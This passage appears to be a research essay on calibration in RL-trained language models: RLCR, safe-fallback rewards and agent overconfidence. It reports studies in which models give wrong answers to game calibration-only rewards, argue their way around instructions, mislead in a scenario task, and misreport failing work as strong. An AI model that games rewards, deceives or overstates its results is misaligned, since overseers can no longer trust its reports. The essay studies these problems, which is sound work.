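We should expect some of this change from a maximiser. Suppose the evidence makes answer A 70% likely and answer B 30% likely. A good predictor gives A a probability of 0.7. But if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time earns 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 on average, while one that always answers A earns 0.7. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1. Because that probability is now closer to a choice than a forecast, a value near 1 doesn't establish that the model has become certain of A.

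*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared how well Llama 2 and OLMo models predicted text before and after RLHF, using nine collections that included web pages, news stories and conversations with assistants. The RLHF versions did consistently worse, even on the assistant conversations, which resemble what they had learned to produce. Training both versions further on the target text didn't close the gap.

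Li and colleagues think this happens because RLHF models produce long responses by steering towards certain phrases. They sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. The most common ten-word sequence for a prompt appeared in about 60 of the RLHF model's 100 responses. While continuing its own text, an RLHF model gave its top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the original model. The repeated phrases work like an outline, which lets the model predict how its response will go and prepare for the later parts.

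On their account, any agent that pursues a long-term goal has to make its future actions predictable to itself, while a predictor has to preserve the real uncertainty about what other people might write. They suggest that the trade-off may be fundamental, and that future systems might combine an agent with a separate predictor. (Scientist AI is not itself such a combination, because it contains no agent, but its designers say that its predictor could screen an untrusted agent's proposals.)

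This is a good argument that one set of token probabilities can't be used both to predict arbitrary documents and to choose actions, but a weaker argument that an agent pursuing goals can't have calibrated beliefs. An engineer can be certain that she will follow her launch plan and still give a calibrated forecast of the weather. Li and colleagues measured how well the models predicted arbitrary documents, not how well they estimated probabilities when asked.

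More recent models also become more confident under reinforcement learning. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a reward for correct answers. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured only where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.31 to 0.36.

### Paying for honest confidence

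When software can check the answers, developers often give the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.05, while answering "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is the better choice whenever it has any chance of being right. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so nothing in the training keeps that confidence accurate.

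Damani and colleagues proposed *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR). The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and it earns

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct,

−q² if it is wrong.

This is the old reward minus the Brier score. If the answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For any answer, the model does best to state q = p, which gives an expected reward of p², so it should also choose the answer most likely to be correct.

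Both terms are necessary. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, and it could also give an answer it knows is wrong.

| What the model does | Expected reward for correctness alone | Expected reward for the Brier score alone | Expected reward for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its best answer and states 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Gives its best answer and states 1 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
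| Gives a wrong answer and states 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding only correctness gives a model no reason to state its confidence honestly. Rewarding only the Brier score favours deliberately wrong answers, because the model can be sure they are wrong and report 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models may exploit earlier methods in this way, since those methods trained only for calibration. Adding the logarithmic score to the correctness reward has the same problem, because the honest 60% answer would earn about −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. They prove that the combined reward works for bounded proper scoring rules on a suitable scale, but the logarithmic score is unbounded.

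The theorem identifies the behaviour that earns the most reward but doesn't guarantee that training will produce it, so Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets it hadn't trained on. Their main measure was *expected calibration error*, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy.

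| Reward | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On unfamiliar questions it halved the error to 0.21, which is still large. When Damani and colleagues trained the model on maths instead, the Brier term cut the calibration error on maths from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7% with the term and 72.9% without it. On other subjects it cut the error from 0.49 to 0.25, and accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

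Ordinary reinforcement learning is often said to harm calibration, but on HotpotQA it reduced the model's calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37. This happened because the model was right more often. The remaining error equals the share of questions it got wrong, as it would if the model claimed about 100% confidence every time. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so users could not rely on it to decide which answers to trust.

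With the Brier term, stated confidence favoured the right answer 69% of the time. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but most of that improvement came from lowering confidence generally, since stating 62% confidence on every question would have scored about 0.24. The trained model's confidence therefore gives some information about which questions it will get wrong, but not much.

The reward affected calibration more than prompting did. When Damani and colleagues told the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they stopped the RLCR model from reasoning this way, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the correctness-trained model's.

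### What the model knows but doesn't state

The correctness-trained model's stated confidence was useless, but the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answers were informative. On HotpotQA, these probabilities favoured right answers over wrong ones 72% of the time, slightly better than the RLCR model's stated confidence. They were badly calibrated, though, because they were much too high on average.

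The maths results are less clear. Token probabilities did barely better than chance, at 52%, while a second model that Damani and colleagues trained to judge the first one's solutions reached 78%. But the second model learned from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, so it may have picked up knowledge that the first model lacked.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports another case in which rewards failed to change what a model stated. The researchers trained a larger model, Qwen3-14B, on trivia questions with an RLCR-style reward. After 437 training steps, its average stated confidence was still between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. Supervised training on examples of the confidence the model should state reduced the calibration error to 0.03.

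This is a failed replication of a sort, but a weak one, because the researchers had done little tuning and claim only that calibration didn't emerge easily. The small incentive may partly explain the result. If a model is right 75% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.92, lowering that to 0.75 would raise its average reward by only 0.17², or about 0.03. Getting one more question right would raise the reward far more, so noise could easily hide the benefit of better calibration.

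### Whether accuracy and calibration compete

Ma and colleagues found a more serious problem with RLCR. On a set of difficult competition maths problems, it improved calibration but noticeably reduced accuracy compared with ordinary training. They argue that the two goals are in basic conflict because confident responses tend to be correct, so making correct responses more common also raises average confidence. They prove that if the model is already overconfident, the adjustment that most improves accuracy partly opposes the one that most improves calibration.

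The proof assumes that the model's accuracy stays fixed, and this assumption matters a great deal. Suppose a model is right half the time, with a confidence of 0.95 when it is right and 0.85 when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 0.90, which exceeds its accuracy by 0.40. If training raises its accuracy to 60% and leaves those two confidence levels unchanged, its average confidence rises to 0.91, but the gap shrinks to 0.31 because accuracy rises more than confidence. Ordinary training had roughly this effect on HotpotQA.

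Ma and colleagues' remedy also suggests that the conflict between accuracy and calibration isn't fundamental. They give separate rewards to the part of the response that solves the problem and the part that states a confidence, and each reward adjusts only its own part. They compare the stated confidence with the average success of several attempts at the same problem, as well as with the single result. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of eight, for example, 0.75 is a steadier target than 1 or 0. Across five sets of maths problems, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary training and beat RLCR by 4.3%. It cut the original model's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128. The accuracy that RLCR lost therefore seems to come from how it mixed the two rewards.

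Other methods also adjust how the rewards interact. *UCPO* separates confident responses from uncertain ones during training to stop models from exploiting rewards for admitting uncertainty. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier term but also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

### Rewarding a safe alternative

A developer can also reward good choices directly, without asking the model for a confidence. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and some amount c in between for a safe fallback, such as answering "I don't know" or undoing changes to a database. A maximiser should attempt the task only if its chance of success exceeds c, so the reward sets a threshold like the one in the launch decision.

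Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to learn this. Arora and colleagues trained a small network to solve mazes, each with a safe square that was easy to reach. With c at 0.4, the network soon went to the safe square every time and stopped solving mazes. The training signal shrinks as one outcome becomes nearly certain, so once a network almost always goes to the safe square, training does very little to make it try the maze again. Similarly, the seller who drops a good price after a few refusals never learns that the goods would have sold at that price.

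Arora and colleagues therefore train the model to maximise

(1 − c) log(probability of success) + c log(1 − probability of error),

which becomes infinitely bad as the chance of success approaches zero. On difficult maths problems from the AIME competition, a model trained with c = 0.8 made errors on 8.9% of problems, compared with 79.1% for a model rewarded only for success. It solved only 3.1 percentage points fewer. The method also gave more correct answers and fewer errors than RLCR with a rule that the model must abstain below a certain confidence.

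Even so, the cautious model attempted more problems than it should have to maximise the original reward. The success-only model solved at most 20.9% of the problems, so the cautious one solved at most 17.8%, and at most two-thirds of its answers were right. An agent that answered only when its chance of being right exceeded 80% would have got a larger share right. The new objective may be partly responsible. When a problem's chance of success p is below c, the model maximises the objective by attempting it with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p). With c = 0.8 and p = 0.1, that is about 22% of the time, whereas an agent maximising the original reward would never attempt the problem.

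### Reasoning towards a rewarded conclusion

In all these experiments, the reward depends on the truth of the answer. If a reward depends on something else, training can favour bad arguments. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found that when reinforcement learning rewarded choices that went against the written instructions, models increasingly gave arguments for not following them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found similar behaviour when models had learned their rules in earlier training rather than from the prompt. The models still remembered the rules but interpreted them more narrowly, so that the rules no longer seemed to apply.

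The reward used in training probably caused this. Rewarding the final choice reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. When only true answers are rewarded, good reasoning tends to earn more reward than bad reasoning, but when a fixed conclusion is rewarded, any argument that reaches it is reinforced. An engineer paid for every launch has a similar incentive to find arguments that the device is sound.

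Goals in the task itself can have a similar effect. In *Trilemma* (2026), an agent has to assign work without revealing that two people, Alice and Carol, have privately refused to work with a third. In one example, the agent first recognises that calling Alice well suited to a task would contradict her own assessment, but eventually concludes that the claim isn't a lie.

However, *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models were more likely to be honest if they reasoned before giving a recommendation, and that longer reasoning made them more honest still. The researchers think that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, so a model that keeps reasoning tends to move towards honesty. This is compatible with the earlier findings if the effect of reasoning depends on whether something else, such as a reward or a conflicting duty, favours the false conclusion.

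None of this establishes that the models came to believe their own arguments. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that a model's explanation of an answer gives no special insight into how the model produced it, and that a later answer doesn't reveal what the model believed earlier. A model might write a bad justification that had no influence on its choice.

Agolli argues that trying to prevent motivated reasoning by training a model to drop any conclusion it judges unjustified can backfire. Rewarding agreement between conclusions and self-assessments might improve the reasoning, but it might also just teach the model to approve whatever it concludes. The self-assessment may also have less information than the process it judges. The model trained on HotpotQA may be an example, since its stated confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones but its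 token probabilities did. Agolli suggests treating a negative self-assessment as a reason to check a conclusion, not to drop it automatically.

### Agents that overrate their own work

Commercial models that carry out long tasks are often very overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models of the time 100 difficult programming tasks. For each task, a second agent running on the same model inspected the finished code and estimated the probability that it worked.

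| Model | Average estimated chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Selection could explain some of this. The first agent submits code that looks right to it, and the second agent has the same blind spots, so the second agent's estimate is likely to be too high for the same reason as in the optimiser's curse. But the agents were also overconfident before anyone had written any code, when Gemini's average estimate was 99%.

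Seeing more of the work didn't help the models much in telling successes from failures. Estimates made before the attempt separated the two slightly better than estimates made afterwards, although the differences weren't statistically significant. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates partway through, confidence usually fell as the work went on, but about as much for tasks that succeeded as for those that failed. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was 17%, below its actual success rate. It was closer to calibrated at that point than at the end, but hardly better at telling which tasks would succeed.

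Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT only lowered all its estimates by a similar amount. A simple statistical correction to the original estimates reduced the error to 0.01 without the model learning anything new about the code. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more for failed tasks than for successful ones, which suggests that the search found real problems, but with only 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

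Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found overconfidence in every model they tested. Most models were somewhat better than chance at predicting which of 1,140 short programming tasks they would solve. More capable models were generally no better at this, although successive Claude models did improve. On longer tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models that reason at length before answering did no better than others.

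Overconfidence also affects what agents do next. In one task in *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent concluded that its program was in a "strong state" although its average score was about 17, against 3,395 for the baseline it was trying to beat. Agents often responded to poor results by adjusting details instead of questioning the approach, so they kept using methods that didn't work.

These studies are good evidence that deployed agents can be badly calibrated about their own success, but they don't establish that training the agents to act caused this, because the researchers compared finished models and didn't vary the training reward. Claude's calibration also improved as it became more capable, which counts against the idea that better agents must know less about themselves.

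### Whether stated beliefs explain choices

An agent that overstates its probability of success can still decide sensibly if its decisions don't depend on the probability it states. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine contracts for programming tasks, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered. Before each decision, the models saw the results of the contracts they had already accepted.

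GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profit rose. But it got barely better at distinguishing the tasks it could do from those it couldn't, and its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate.

Barkan and colleagues fitted a utility function to each model's choices and found that the choices were consistent with maximising expected utility given the stated probabilities. They conclude that the models lost money because their beliefs were too optimistic, not because they chose badly given those beliefs. They infer that Sonnet 3.5 was averse to risk, but its behaviour would also fit a model that acts on lower probabilities than it states. For example, a model that states a 70% chance of success and declines the contract might dislike losses more than twice as much as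 it likes gains, or it might be acting on a probability below 50%. Levine's warning about inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour applies here too.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a method that does not require knowing the utilities. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a certain disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. They then apply two tests.

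The first test checks whether the stated probability reflects all the relevant information the model has. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of being ill, and decides to treat half of them. If 40% of the treated patients turn out to be ill and only 20% of the others, its decisions contain information that its stated probability leaves out. An agent whose credence really was 30% for every patient might still treat some and not others, but its choices would be unrelated to who was ill.

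The second test checks whether the stated probability guides action. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model should become more likely to choose acts that are better when the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues allow some randomness in the choices, so the model doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser. They prove that, for an agent of this broad kind, the stated probabilities could be its real beliefs only if it passes both tests. Passing the first isn't enough, because an agent that stated random numbers and made random choices would pass it.

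Across four medical settings, the models' decisions contained information that their stated probabilities lacked. The discrepancy was fairly small for the strongest models, which behaved much like an agent acting on its stated beliefs. A model can also fail without concealing anything. For example, a model that rounds 27% and 33% to 30% when it answers, but not when it decides, would fail the first test. The tests also don't measure calibration, since an agent can sincerely act on a badly mistaken belief.

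Better beliefs can also help an agent that already searches hard for improvements. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, studied coding agents that repeatedly edit the software around a language model to improve its test results. An agent that simply keeps the highest-scoring version may choose one that scored well by luck. The researchers had some agents keep a written list of beliefs about what works, with a confidence level and the evidence for each. Before testing an edit, these agents predict its effect, and afterwards they correct the beliefs that led to the prediction.

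These agents did better than otherwise identical ones on all five benchmarks, by 2 to 15 percentage points on tasks that hadn't guided the search. On two benchmarks, the researchers used those tasks to pick the best of three finalists from each method, so these estimates are slightly too high. Another model also predicted the effects of edits more accurately when it had the list than when it had a copy with false contents, so the benefit didn't come only from keeping organised notes. The improvements didn't always hold when conditions changed. On one benchmark, the winning software copied all of its notes into every step, and when the researchers replaced the underlying model with a wordier one, the software ran out of space on up to 99 of 372 tasks.
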